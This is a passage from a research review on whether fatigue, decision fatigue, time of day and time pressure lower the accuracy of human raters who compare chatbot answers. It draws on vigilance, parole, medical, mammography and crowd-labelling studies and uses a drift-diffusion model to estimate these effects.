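*Examining the Role of Task Requirements* (Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues, 2018) shows how a deadline can turn that slowness into errors. In the study, 57 students compared pairs of coloured letters for 40 minutes, and one version of the task relied more on memory. Accuracy declined more steeply in the memory version only when the researchers applied a response deadline in their analysis. Eye tracking showed that people took increasingly long to take in the letters and respond in both versions. By analogy,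 the timers on some Google projects could cause tired raters to make errors that they would avoid by taking longer if they set their own pace.

Raters also have to understand the answers they compare, whereas most vigilance experiments test sight or hearing. Of the 138 conditions in the 1995 meta-analysis, only four combined a slow pace with letters, numbers or other symbols. The one that didn't rely on memory showed no loss of discrimination, while the three that did showed a loss with an average effect size of 0.78. Four conditions are too few to support a conclusion, and preference work doesn't clearly belong to either group. A rater can see two short answers side by side, but with two long ones has to remember the first, along with several pages of guidelines, while reading the second.

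Gyles, Yamani and McCarley tested judgment more directly in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit numbers and decided whether the set came from a group averaging 510 or one averaging 490. The higher group was the signal and appeared 20% of the time. The researchers analysed 180 people over 12 minutes with a model much like the rater formula, in which a person either judges the numbers or lapses and guesses. Lapses rose from about 5% of trials in the first four minutes to about 7% in the last four. Participants got slightly better at telling the groups apart, and the hit rate fell by only about one percentage point, which is not clear evidence of a decline.

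The task lasted twelve minutes, much less than a rater's shift, and adding up the evidence from four numbers is much simpler than checking a lease. Still, the result suggests that lapses can increase while overall performance hardly changes. Rann and Almor point out that practice can hide a decline in vigilance early in a task. Similarly, a rater on a new project might learn the guidelines and lose concentration in the same afternoon, and average label quality would show neither change.

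Attention also fades in tasks that require more understanding. *Switching between a computer monitor and virtual reality* cites evidence that attention declines as people watch online lectures. However, *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* questions how far laboratory results apply to office work, since many vigilance tasks are boring and undemanding. It also suggests investigating whether people become more likely to download malware as they work through their email.

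Spotting a rare but serious error in a fluent answer is the part of preference work that most resembles Mackworth's clock, and it is much like finding the one dangerous message in an inbox. In the lease example, the rater has to suspect the polished paragraphs before opening the lease to check them. If nearly every answer that day has been sound, the rater has learned to expect nothing wrong and has less reason to look. Because these errors are rare, the growing reluctance found in vigilance experiments could apply, together with lapses. Leaving the text on the screen also protects less against these errors than against obvious mistakes, because the rater has to make an effort to find them.

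The effect could be serious but barely visible in the data. Suppose 20 of 1,000 comparisons contain such an error, and the share a rater catches falls from 84% to 69% over a session, as in the earlier example. The rater would miss about three more errors. Even if all three misses changed the label, 99.7% of the labels would stay the same, but the three that changed would favour answers with serious mistakes.

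## Do people who judge case after case get worse or fall back on defaults?

Preference rating also resembles the work of parole judges, doctors, exam scorers and radiologists, who decide one case after another. Decision fatigue is the disputed idea that making many decisions lowers the quality of later ones or pushes people towards defaults. A default is the option that takes the least effort or feels safest, such as denying parole. For a rater, it might be the left-hand answer, or "slightly better" on a scale that includes it.

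None of the studies below tested people who compare chatbot answers. The closest ones tested crowd workers who labelled images for AI datasets, and scorers who marked recorded speech.

### Parole rulings before and after a break

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) provides the best-known evidence. It analysed 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole requests, that eight judges in Israel made on 50 days. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, spent about six minutes on each, and stopped for a morning snack and for lunch. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After the break, the share returned to about 65%. Granting a request also took more work. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and the written verdicts were nearly twice as long. The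 researchers suggested that mentally tired judges had simplified their work by leaving things as they were.

The researchers did not measure the judges' fatigue, and they acknowledged that they could not separate the effect of rest from that of food. The drop almost to zero also depends on the last cases in each session. When they counted 80% of the cases in each session instead of 95%, the drop was about 45 percentage points instead of 65.

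The argument only works if the mix of strong and weak cases stays the same throughout a session. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and reported that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually went last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained when they controlled for whether the prisoner had a lawyer.

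Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, pointed out a subtler problem, which is that the share of favourable rulings can fall steeply before a break without any fatigue. He simulated a judge who never tires and hears cases in random order, but who avoids starting a long case just before a break. Because favourable rulings take longer, fewer of them fit into the last few minutes. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases would fit, against 46% of the unfavourable ones. If 36% of all requests deserve to succeed, favourable rulings make up about 13% of the cases that still fit.

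This explanation requires the judge to guess how long the next case will take. When Glöckner removed that foresight, the fall disappeared. It returned when he left out the last 5% of cases, as Danziger and colleagues had done, and also let each ruling depend partly on the one before. He also doubted the size of the original effect, which was 1.96 standard deviations. When 23 laboratories tried to reproduce mental depletion in 2,142 people, they found an effect of 0.04.

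Two of the original authors and two colleagues have since studied new cases from the same parole system. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) found that the share of requests granted fell from 60% to around 30% over a session in 804 rulings, including the final cases. That is still a very large fall. Eleven other case characteristics were balanced across the session, whether a lawyer was present did not explain the trend, and tests of Glöckner's predictions gave his account little support. But Meier and colleagues don't claim to know whether fatigue, hunger or mood causes the fall, and nobody can say whether the later rulings were worse, because a parole ruling has no known right answer.

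### Doctors and financial analysts

In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) analysed a much larger dataset of 262,456 visits to 2,909 Australian doctors. They expected tired doctors to prescribe more antibiotics, which patients often ask for, and fewer statins, which a doctor may have to persuade a patient without symptoms to take. Antibiotic prescriptions rose from 10% of visits for the first patient of the day to 16.6% for the fortieth, while statin prescriptions fell from 4.7% to 1.9%. However, opioid prescriptions, which they also expected to rise, did not change significantly.

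In *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026) examined two million visits to Israeli military clinics. Doctors gave sick leave in 12.4% of visits between 8 and 9 am and in 8.0% between 4 and 5 pm. Antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections showed no consistent trend. The researchers attribute the fall in sick leave to decision fatigue, but they measured fatigue only by the time of the appointment. Soldiers who feel too ill to work may come earlier in the day, which could also explain the fall.

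A study of 605,835 earnings forecasts found that financial analysts became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb as they issued more forecasts in a day. Choudhury and Saravanan (2026) include it among the 23 studies they review in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*. The analysts also dealt with important firms earlier in the day, so their later forecasts may be worse partly because they cared less about the firms they left until later. Another study in the review covers 39,157 American bail and release decisions and found small, inconsistent effects.

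A weakness of these studies is that almost any trend can be interpreted as fatigue. Prescribing more antibiotics counts as taking the easy way out, and so does granting less sick leave. To test the idea properly, researchers have to state in advance which way decisions will move and compare tired and fresh people judging the same kinds of case.

### Swedish nurses on overlapping shifts

In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied nurses on Sweden's medical advice line, who listen to callers and rate on a five-level scale how urgently each one needs to see someone. The team first explored 203,100 earlier judgments to find a fair comparison. It then fixed its hypotheses and analysis, and a journal accepted the plan before the team had access to the new data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses.

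The main comparison uses a few hours in the afternoon when morning and afternoon shifts overlap. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. Calls went to whoever was free, so whether a caller reached a tired nurse or a fresh one was close to random. The same nurses also worked both kinds of shift on different days. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after breaks of 8 to 40 minutes, using only breaks with at least five calls in quick succession on either side.

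They reasoned that fatigue makes information more costly to gather, so a tired nurse will ask less and rely more on what she already expects. This led to two predictions:

- Tired nurses will more often give their own usual rating for that type of call, for example the one they most often give for chest pain.
- Tired nurses will give higher urgency ratings on average, because sending a caller to a doctor is safer than asking more questions.

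They used Bayes factors to test each prediction in both comparisons. A Bayes factor of 22 for no effect means the data were 22 times more probable if fatigue made no difference than if it had the predicted effect.

| Comparison | Outcome | Estimated effect of fatigue (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of morning shift against start of afternoon shift | Odds of giving the usual rating | × 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
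| End of morning shift against start of afternoon shift | Urgency, in standard deviations | +0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) | 22 |
| Before a break against after it | Odds of giving the usual rating | × 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
| Before a break against after it | Urgency, in standard deviations | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 |

All four results favour no effect, and both estimates before breaks are in the opposite direction to the one predicted. But the Bayes factors make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because they depend on how large an effect the analysis allowed for. This analysis allowed for shifts of ten points or more on a scale from 0 to 4, so a small effect counted against the prediction. If we instead expect effects of around 0.2 standard deviations, the size the researchers planned to be able to detect, a rough calculation from their published estimates reduces the factor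 of 22 to about 1, which favours neither side. The two results for breaks still favour no effect by about ten to one or more.

At the upper limits of the intervals, a nurse near the end of a shift would rate urgency about 0.15 points higher and would give her usual rating about 53% of the time instead of 48%. These limits are consistent with a small effect, but not with one nearly as large as the fall in the parole data.

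A researcher could easily have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same records, because nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 am and 19.3% at around 6 pm. Andersson and colleagues think this probably reflects who calls at different hours. For the same reason, they are suspicious of patterns like the one in an earlier study, where 150 nurses on a medical helpline made more cautious decisions the longer they had gone without a break.

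They say their results do not rule out a weaker or subtler effect, or one that appears only in particular settings. They did not ask the nurses how tired they felt, they inferred breaks from gaps between calls, and the nurses had software to guide their questions. They also had no record of which ratings were correct. If tired nurses had made more mistakes in both directions, the average urgency could have stayed the same.

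### People who score tests and read mammograms

Exam scoring is closer to preference rating, because scorers apply written guidelines to one answer after another. Researchers can also measure scorers' accuracy by mixing in answers whose correct score is already known. Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, did this with 72 people who scored about 14,000 recordings from the speaking part of TOEFL, a test of English. The scorers worked under four schedules that differed in total hours per day and in how long they worked on a task without stopping. Those with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more accurate and more consistent. This is the most direct evidence in this section that the length of a rater's session can matter.

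Scorers also gain experience over weeks and months. Davis (2014) notes earlier findings that people who mark essays become more consistent with themselves but don't necessarily agree more with other markers. A marker may settle into a private rule about what a good essay looks like. But in *The influence of training and experience on rater performance* (2016), agreement with reference scores kept improving as scorers of spoken English gained experience. The most accurate scorers also took longer to decide and went back to the example answers more often.

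Radiologists who screen for breast cancer look for something rare, much like a rater looking for a serious factual error. In England, two experts examine each woman's mammograms. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, planned a trial in which the second expert would read each batch in the opposite order from the first. If attention fades during a batch, the two experts would then be least attentive on different women, so together they should miss fewer cancers. The trial included more than a million women, and reversing the order made no difference to the number of cancers found. However, the batches were short, with a median of 35 women.

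Many experts worked through several batches without stopping, which allowed a later analysis of longer sessions. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts as they assessed up to 200 women after a break. Cancer detection did not change significantly. The experts sped up from 74 to 55 seconds per woman, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Most of the women they no longer recalled did not have cancer, so overall accuracy improved. The researchers think the experts became more reluctant to report a cancer without getting worse at recognising one. This pattern is also the most consistent result in laboratory vigilance experiments.

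A change that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Applied across all 200 women, the published estimate is a fall of about 8% in the odds of detecting a cancer, with an uncertainty range from a fall of about 21% to a rise of 3%. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a drop of about 5% in cancers detected over the first 100 cases, although harder or riskier cases may not have been spread evenly over the session. The two results are compatible with each other and with a small loss.

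Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest several reasons why the experts held up better than people in laboratories. A mammogram stays on the screen, and the experts decide how long to look at it and when to take a break.

### Nine million crowd annotations

The largest study of people who label data for AI also found little decline. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analysed nine million annotations from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other workers' questions and answers. The researchers counted a description or answer as correct if most of the workers who checked it agreed.

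| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

People who checked answers also became about 25% faster, going from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4, with no loss of accuracy.

These figures are weaker evidence about tiredness than they seem, because "start" and "end" refer to a worker's whole time on the task, which could last for months. Someone who worked carefully every morning and carelessly every evening would show a flat line, since each part of the record would contain both. The study is therefore evidence about gradual loss of interest or long-term wear, but hardly any evidence about fatigue late in a session.

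The trend also covers only people who completed at least 100 tasks, or roughly five to seven hours of work. For image descriptions, that was 657 of 2,674 workers. They produced 94.5% of the descriptions, so the trend describes most of the data, but it excludes anyone who tired of the work and left early. In a separate experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues varied how accurate workers had to be for their work to be accepted. Among the 267 who could see their score and needed 96%, 200 stopped working once they fell below it. Across all conditions, workers did not adjust their accuracy to the requirement. Those who expected rejection mostly quit, which is harder for a rater who depends on one employer for a week's income.

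Workers also had two and a half hours for a task that took about four minutes, and they could stop whenever they liked. A five-minute limit on essay-length answers would put raters under much more time pressure.

Workers can also keep a high accuracy score while putting in less effort. Hata and colleagues found that about 7% of the workers who described images ended up submitting nearly the same phrases for every picture. The phrases were true, so other workers approved them.

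*Cascading Biases* (2022) looked directly for such shortcuts among crowd workers who wrote questions about passages of text. Its measures included how little time workers spent and how much they copied from the passage. The average correlation between each habit and the number of items a worker had already done was close to zero, ranging from −0.09 to 0.02. But workers gain practice as well as fatigue as they do more items, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

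### When one judgment pulls the next

A rater's choice can also depend on what came just before, even at the start of a session. Researchers call this a sequence effect. While re-scoring texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed that after several very opinionated texts in a row, the next one seemed more neutral than it otherwise would have, which is a contrast effect. *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021) gives a similar example, in which people judge whether products match a search for "paella pan". An ordinary saucepan looks more relevant after a run of products unrelated to cooking than after a run of real paella pans.

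The next decision can lean toward or against recent ones. In the parole data, a judge who had granted a large share of requests earlier that day was more likely to grant the next. Other judges seem to expect their decisions to balance out, as a gambler expects red after a run of black. A rater who has chosen the answer on the left five times in a row might feel that the one on the right is due.

Part of the problem is that people have to learn what is normal. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment in which workers saw items one at a time and said where each ranked in the whole set, without being able to revise earlier answers. They had nothing to compare the first item with, so they couldn't rank it properly, and the average score an item received varied with its position. The order of questions about a single item can matter too. *Annotation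 Sensitivity* (2023) cites a study in which annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, but 39.3% when they were first asked whether the tweet was offensive.

Unlike fatigue, sequence effects depend on what the earlier items were, not how many there were. A fresh rater can show them on the second comparison of the day, and a long rest may not prevent them. Researchers can separate the two by giving each rater the same items in a different random order. Fatigue will lower accuracy towards the end whatever the order, while sequence effects will make choices about an item vary with what the rater saw before it. If everyone sees the items in the same order, a run of difficult items near the end will look like fatigue.

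Side-by-side comparison should reduce contrast effects, since raters judge each answer against the other. Raters who also have to say how much better an answer is are more exposed to these effects, because their idea of "much better" may shift with the last few pairs. The gambler's error can still affect a simple choice between left and right, but it probably does little harm. If a rater would choose the better answer 88% of the time, and the previous choice adds or subtracts 0.3 inside the brackets of the rater formula, the chance alternates between about 91% and 85%, and the average stays close to 88%.

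### How large an effect is plausible for raters?

Evidence from other kinds of work suggests that a rested rater who sets the pace and can stop at any time would lose between zero and about two percentage points of accuracy over a session. The nurses showed at most a small shift, the mammogram readers missed few additional cancers, if any, and the crowd workers' accuracy changed by about one point over months. If lapses rose from 5% to 7%, as in the number-judging experiment described earlier, a rater's 88% chance of choosing the better answer would fall by less than one point.

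A larger loss, of several points or more, is plausible when raters can't slow down or stop. The nurses, radiologists and crowd workers could all take longer over a hard case, and most of them could rest or leave. A timer, a quota or the fear of losing a project removes that protection. No study here shows what tired people do without it, but Ling and colleagues found that scorers did better in shorter sessions, which is a reason to expect them to do worse.

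A tired rater will still choose correctly when a glance is enough to see which answer is better. But when the difference is hidden, as in the lease example, the rater has to decide to look for it, and the easy default is not to. Average accuracy over a whole dataset could therefore stay almost level while accuracy on comparisons with hidden differences drops much further.

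## Does the time of day matter?

The study of Israeli military doctors used the time of day as its measure of fatigue, but the time of day can also affect people who have just started work, because alertness follows the body's daily clock. Changes in alertness or performance that follow this clock are called circadian effects. No published study appears to have measured circadian effects on preference labels for AI. The closest evidence comes from laboratory tests of attention, a smaller number of experiments on judgment, and records of people who labelled images.

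### The body clock and sleep pressure

Sleep researchers explain most of the daily rise and fall in alertness with two processes. Sleep pressure builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The body clock runs on a cycle of about 24 hours whether or not the person has slept. It supports alertness most in the early evening and least in the early morning, according to *Hemispheric efficiency during the day*.

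Borbély (2022), in *The two‐process model of sleep regulation*, recalls how researchers found that slow waves in recordings of brain activity are a measure of sleep pressure. The waves are strongest at the start of sleep, fade as it goes on, and are stronger after a night without sleep. The two-process model is a simplification, and the evidence for it is mixed. Dijk (2026), in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, reviews 40 years of experiments on people and describes some findings that contradict the model's assumptions and others that support them.

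For much of the day the two processes offset each other, because the clock promotes alertness more strongly as sleep pressure builds. Late at night both reduce alertness. A rater who got up at 7 am and is still working at 3 am has been awake for 20 hours and is also near the clock's low point. A rater who slept until 9 pm is near the same low point at 3 am, but has been awake for only six hours. A developer who simply compared labels from 3 am with labels from 3 pm could not separate the effects of the clock from those of time awake.

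Researchers separate the effects of time awake from those of the body clock with an experiment called forced desynchrony. Volunteers live without daylight or clocks on an artificial "day" of, for example, 28 hours. The body clock can't adjust to a day that long and keeps to its own cycle, so over several weeks the volunteers are awake at every point of it. Researchers can then compare people who have been awake equally long at different points in the cycle. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) cites an experiment by McHill and colleagues that departed from the 24-hour day. In that experiment, lapses of attention and reported alertness followed the body clock, whether or not people were also short of sleep.

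### What lost sleep does to attention

The standard test in this field is the psychomotor vigilance task. *Classifying attentional vulnerability to total sleep deprivation using baseline features* describes a common version that lasts ten minutes. A counter appears on a screen after a random wait of one to nine seconds, and the person presses a button as quickly as possible. Researchers count any response slower than half a second as a lapse. This kind of lapse is different from the lapse (ε) in the rater formula.

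Even partial sleep loss clearly worsens performance on this task. In *Novel Measures to Assess the Effects of Partial Sleep Deprivation*, 18 people responded in 336 milliseconds on average after normal sleep and 375 after partial sleep loss (standardised effect 1.03). They also had more lapses (standardised effect 0.80), and their accuracy fell from 99% to 97%.

These are large effects by the standards of psychology, but we can't calculate from them how many preference labels would be wrong. A 39-millisecond delay could matter to a driver, but a rater who spends three minutes on a comparison won't notice it and can reread anything missed in a brief lapse. A short night's sleep also raised drowsiness more than it lowered performance among the firefighters, police officers and soldiers described earlier.

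People also differ widely in how well they cope with short sleep. *Interindividual differences in attentional vulnerability moderate cognitive performance during sleep restriction* followed 15 young men through several days of short sleep and recovery. Lapses in attention changed significantly among the more vulnerable men but not among the less vulnerable. The researchers defined vulnerability by how much each man's lapses had increased, so the grouping describes how the men differed but can't predict who will struggle.

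Evidence on night work is harder to interpret because night workers usually sleep less as well as working against their body clocks. *Shift rotation, circadian misalignment and excessive body weight influence psychomotor performance* describes a study in which shift workers did a five-minute version of the task before and after work on six days. The researchers linked performance to rotating shifts and to a mismatch between work and the body clock. However, they added together the lapses from before and after work, so their score doesn't measure how much anyone's performance declined during a shift.

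### Do people judge worse at their less alert hours?

Comparing two answers takes judgment as well as attention, and far fewer time-of-day experiments have tested judgment. *Stereotypes as Judgmental Heuristics* (Bodenhausen, 1990) reports two. In one, people estimated how likely others were to have certain personal characteristics. In the other, they judged whether students accused of misbehaviour were guilty. "Morning people" relied on stereotypes much more in the evening, and "night people" did so in the morning. Bodenhausen suggested that less alert people are less willing or able to work through the evidence, so they use stereotypes as a simpler way to reach an answer.

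A tired rater might similarly use a shortcut cue, choosing the longer or more confident answer instead of checking the lease. In the rater formula, the cue weight (w) would rise or sensitivity (k) would fall. This inference extends findings about judgments of people to judgments of text, and only some later studies have found the general effect it depends on.

People do better when the time of day suits their chronotype, their natural tendency to be most alert early or late. Psychologists call this synchrony. May, Hasher and Healey (2023) consider the evidence for it robust and say it appears in areas including decision-making and ethical behaviour. They expect the largest effects in people with a strong chronotype and in tasks that need effortful analysis, which would include checking a lease.

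*Chronotype and synchrony effects in human cognitive performance* (Chauhan, Vanova and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, found more mixed evidence. It reports a synchrony effect in 29 of 64 studies of adults aged 18 to 45, and in 10 of 12 studies of older adults. If there were no effect and each study had run one test, about three of the 64 should have found one by chance. But many studies ran several tests, and journals are more likely to publish positive results, so chance could account for more than three. The review counts significant results but doesn't estimate the effect's average size, so it can't show whether the effect would matter in practice.

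Even within a single study, synchrony often appears on one test and not on another. Of the studies Chauhan and colleagues list, one tested 70 students on six tasks and found synchrony only on a spatial one. Another tested 48 students six times between 8 am and 11 pm and found that morning and evening types solved logic problems fastest at their preferred times. A third found no synchrony when 68 students tried to recognise words they had learned. *Chronotype, Time of Day, and Performance on Intelligence Tests* reports synchrony on tests of acquired knowledge but not on tests of reasoning with new material.

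Most people don't have a strong chronotype. In *The role of chronotype*, Martínez-Pérez, Palmero and colleagues (2020) gave a questionnaire to 132 students, and only 18 counted as morning types and 16 as evening types. The evening types showed synchrony on both tasks, and the morning types showed it only in part. If about three-quarters of raters fall in between, an effect measured on the two extremes will overstate the average effect across a workforce.

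Lost sleep may explain part of the apparent synchrony effect. An evening type tested at 8 am is at a bad point in their daily cycle and has probably also got up too early. *No association between chronotype and cardiovascular response to a cognitive challenge*, which timed each morning test to suit the person's usual waking time, found no credible link between chronotype and performance.

*Sustained wakefulness and visual attention* even found the opposite of synchrony. People did an attention task at 8 am and again at 2 am, after 18 hours awake. Evening types responded more slowly at 2 am than at 8 am, while morning types responded faster. The researchers suggest that the evening types had lost more sleep because of the early start. The morning types may also have improved with practice.

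Better experiments could settle some of this, but they are rare. In *Diurnal variation in variables related to cognitive performance*, Munnilari, Bommasamudram and colleagues (2024) found that no study they reviewed met all the requirements for research on the body clock.

### Danish school tests

*Cognitive fatigue influences students' performance on standardized tests* (Sievertsen, Gino and Piovesan, 2016), the largest study of performance by the hour, used the national tests taken by all children in Danish public schools over four school years. Scores fell by 0.9% of a standard deviation for every hour later in the day (95% interval 0.7 to 1.0). A break of 20 to 30 minutes raised them by 1.7% of a standard deviation (1.2 to 2.2), which makes up for nearly two hours of decline. The class timetable and the availability of computers, not the children, determined when each child took the test.

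The effect is small, about 5% of a standard deviation over six hours, which would move an average child from the 50th percentile to the 48th. In HealthDay's *Standardized test scores decline with each passing hour of school*, Gino compared the effect of an hour's delay to that of ten fewer days of schooling. The researchers had about two million tests, so they could detect an effect that most of the synchrony experiments would have missed.

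Investigators have since questioned the data in other papers by Gino. On Many Co-Authors, a site where her collaborators record who handled the data, Sievertsen says that Gino never had access to the raw data for this paper and took no part in the analysis.

The result is weak evidence for a circadian effect, because children who take a test later in the day have also been awake longer and had more lessons. Breaks helped, which suggests that mental fatigue explains at least part of the decline, since half an hour of rest doesn't reset the body clock or reduce the time a child has been awake.

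### Whose clock is it?

A developer looking for such a pattern in preference data will usually start with the server's timestamp for each label. At 18:00 Coordinated Universal Time in January, it is 1 pm in New York, 9 pm in Nairobi and 2 am the next day in Manila. If half the raters worked in New York and half in Manila, one group's worst hours would fall in the other group's daytime, and a real circadian effect could almost disappear from the pooled data. Converting to local time requires knowing where each rater was, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that datasets do not reliably identify even which rater made a choice.

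A rater's local time doesn't show when they woke up or what they did before logging on. Many raters have a second job, so some may start their first comparison of the day after eight hours of other work. Others may have interrupted their sleep, like the Mechanical Turk worker who got up at 3 am for well-paid tasks. Either could look the same in the server's records as a rested night owl.

Raters who can choose their hours will often work when they feel alert, which should make circadian effects smaller than in a laboratory. But raters who depend on the work may have to take it whenever it appears, whether or not they feel alert, as Katya did on a Sunday evening. *Much Ado About Time* (2016), a study of how to collect labels for videos, notes that full-time workers might be available mainly in business hours, so its researchers ran all the methods they wanted to compare at the same time.

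### A time-of-day pattern without a circadian effect

Suppose a project has two groups of raters. Full-time raters know the guidelines well and choose the better answer 90% of the time. People who rate as a second job have had less practice and choose it 80% of the time. Neither group's accuracy changes with the time of day, but the two groups work at different times.

| | 2 pm | 2 am |
|---|---|---|
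| Accuracy of full-time raters | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of second-job raters | 80% | 80% |
| Share of labels from full-time raters | 80% | 20% |
| Accuracy of all labels | 88% | 82% |

Accuracy is six points lower at night even though no rater's performance has changed. A change in the mix of raters can also hide a real effect. If full-time raters instead supplied 20% of the labels at 2 pm and 80% at 2 am, and every rater's accuracy fell by five points at night, overall accuracy would still rise from 82% to 83%, and the developer would wrongly conclude that night work was harmless.

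Comparing each rater's night labels with their own day labels removes this problem, but the prompts may also change with the hour. A project might take prompts from live conversations, with more coding questions during office hours and more personal ones at night, or a vendor might release a difficult batch in the evening. Suppose a rater is right on 90% of easy comparisons and 70% of hard ones at any hour. If three-quarters of the afternoon's comparisons are easy but only a quarter of the night's are, the rater's accuracy will drop from 85% to 75% with no change in alertness.

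### A million image labels, hour by hour

These problems arise in one of the few large datasets that record when people gave their labels. In *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025), 94 people on a professional platform answered simple questions about street images, such as whether an object was a human being. They gave more than a million answers in six days, at an average of 0.9 seconds each, and 4.2% differed from the majority or were "can't solve". On some days this share was high in the early hours of work, lower in the middle and high again towards the end.

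That could be a circadian effect, but people chose their own hours, so each hourly figure averages whoever was working then. In Liao and colleagues' statistical model, which allowed for differences between people, images, questions and days, disagreement fell and then rose with the time since a person's last break of at least ten minutes. The published coefficients put the lowest point at about an hour and a half. The model did not include the hour of the day, so it can't separate the effect of the body clock from that of time on task. In a second dataset, with 18 people and about 176,000 answers, the link with time since a break disappeared once the model allowed for differences between people and images.

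Other studies of labelling also do not measure a circadian effect. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* simulates annotators whose mood and fatigue vary, but does not measure how real labels change. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) uses real timestamps from three people who labelled the sentiment of texts to study agreement and runs of identical labels, not the body clock.

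This evidence supports only a guess about preference raters. A rested person probably chooses about as well at 4 pm as at 10 am. Someone who starts at midnight after a day at another job is more likely to choose noticeably worse, because they have been awake for a long time and are approaching the low point of their body clock.

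## What does hurry do to a comparison?

Even a well-rested rater can have too little time to choose well. People lose accuracy when they decide sooner, an effect psychologists call the speed–accuracy tradeoff. Their standard mathematical account of it leads to the same equation as the Bradley–Terry model. Participants in the experiments in this section chose gambles, divided money, judged search results or picked their favourite films. None compared chatbot answers, so applying the results to preference labels is an inference.

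### Evidence and thresholds

The standard account is the drift-diffusion model, which Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, compares to a tug-of-war. While a person looks at two options, scraps of evidence pull a running total one way or the other, and the person chooses once the total has moved far enough. The total depends on four things:

- **Drift (μ)** is the average evidence for the better option per unit of time. It is large when the difference is easy to see, and zero when the options are equally good.
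- **Noise** is the random variation around the drift. In the calculations below, its variance is one per unit of time.
- **Thresholds (+a and −a)** are the totals at which the person chooses the better or the worse option.
- **Starting point (z)** is the total before any evidence arrives. It is zero for someone who leans neither way.

With z at zero, two formulas follow:

P(better option chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2aμ))

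Mean decision time = (a/μ) · tanh(aμ)

Here tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1. The first formula is the logistic function again, σ(2aμ). *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) sets the drift equal to the difference between two answers' scores, r_A − r_B, which gives the Bradley–Terry model with sensitivity k = 2a. A rater who lowers the threshold a therefore becomes less sensitive to quality, even though they understand the answers as well as before.

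Suppose the drift is 0.5. With a threshold of 2, the rater chooses the better answer 88% of the time and takes 3.05 units of time on average. With a threshold of 1, the rater takes 0.92 units on average but is right 73% of the time. These percentages are the same as those for the rater in the first section whose sensitivity halved. The table adds higher thresholds, and its last two columns show the results for a rater who leans slightly towards one answer from the start.

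| Threshold (a) | Mean decision time, no lean | Better answer chosen, no lean | Better answer chosen, lean of 0.3 towards the worse one | Favoured answer chosen when both are equal, lean of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.71 | 98% | 98% | 54% |
| 3 | 5.43 | 95% | 94% | 55% |
| 2 | 3.05 | 88% | 83% | 57.5% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 73% | 58% | 65% |

Reducing the threshold from 4 to 3 saves 2.3 units of time and lowers accuracy by three points. Reducing it from 2 to 1 saves slightly less time but lowers accuracy by 15 points. A company could therefore shorten a generous time limit once without noticing any harm, then do a lot of damage with a second cut of the same size.

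The letter-comparison experiment suggested that a deadline can turn a tired person's slowness into errors. In the model, if a tired rater picks up evidence half as fast, so that the drift falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the rater would need 12.2 units of time instead of 3.05 to stay 88% accurate. Nobody has shown that fatigue halves the drift of preference raters.

The model also implies that close comparisons take longer, and people's choices support this. Wang and Zaman (2016), in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, asked students which item in each pair they preferred. The students took about two seconds to choose between the mathematicians Gauss and l'Hôpital, and 89% chose Gauss. They took 4.5 seconds to choose between *Titanic* and *The Godfather*, and split 59% to 41%. Sawarni and colleagues use this link between time and closeness to train reward models.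 But a fast choice doesn't always mean a large difference in quality, since the rater may have missed a hidden error.

### How a slight lean grows

Hurry makes choices more random, and it can also strengthen an existing bias, as the last two columns of the table show. This makes it a bigger problem than if it only added randomness.

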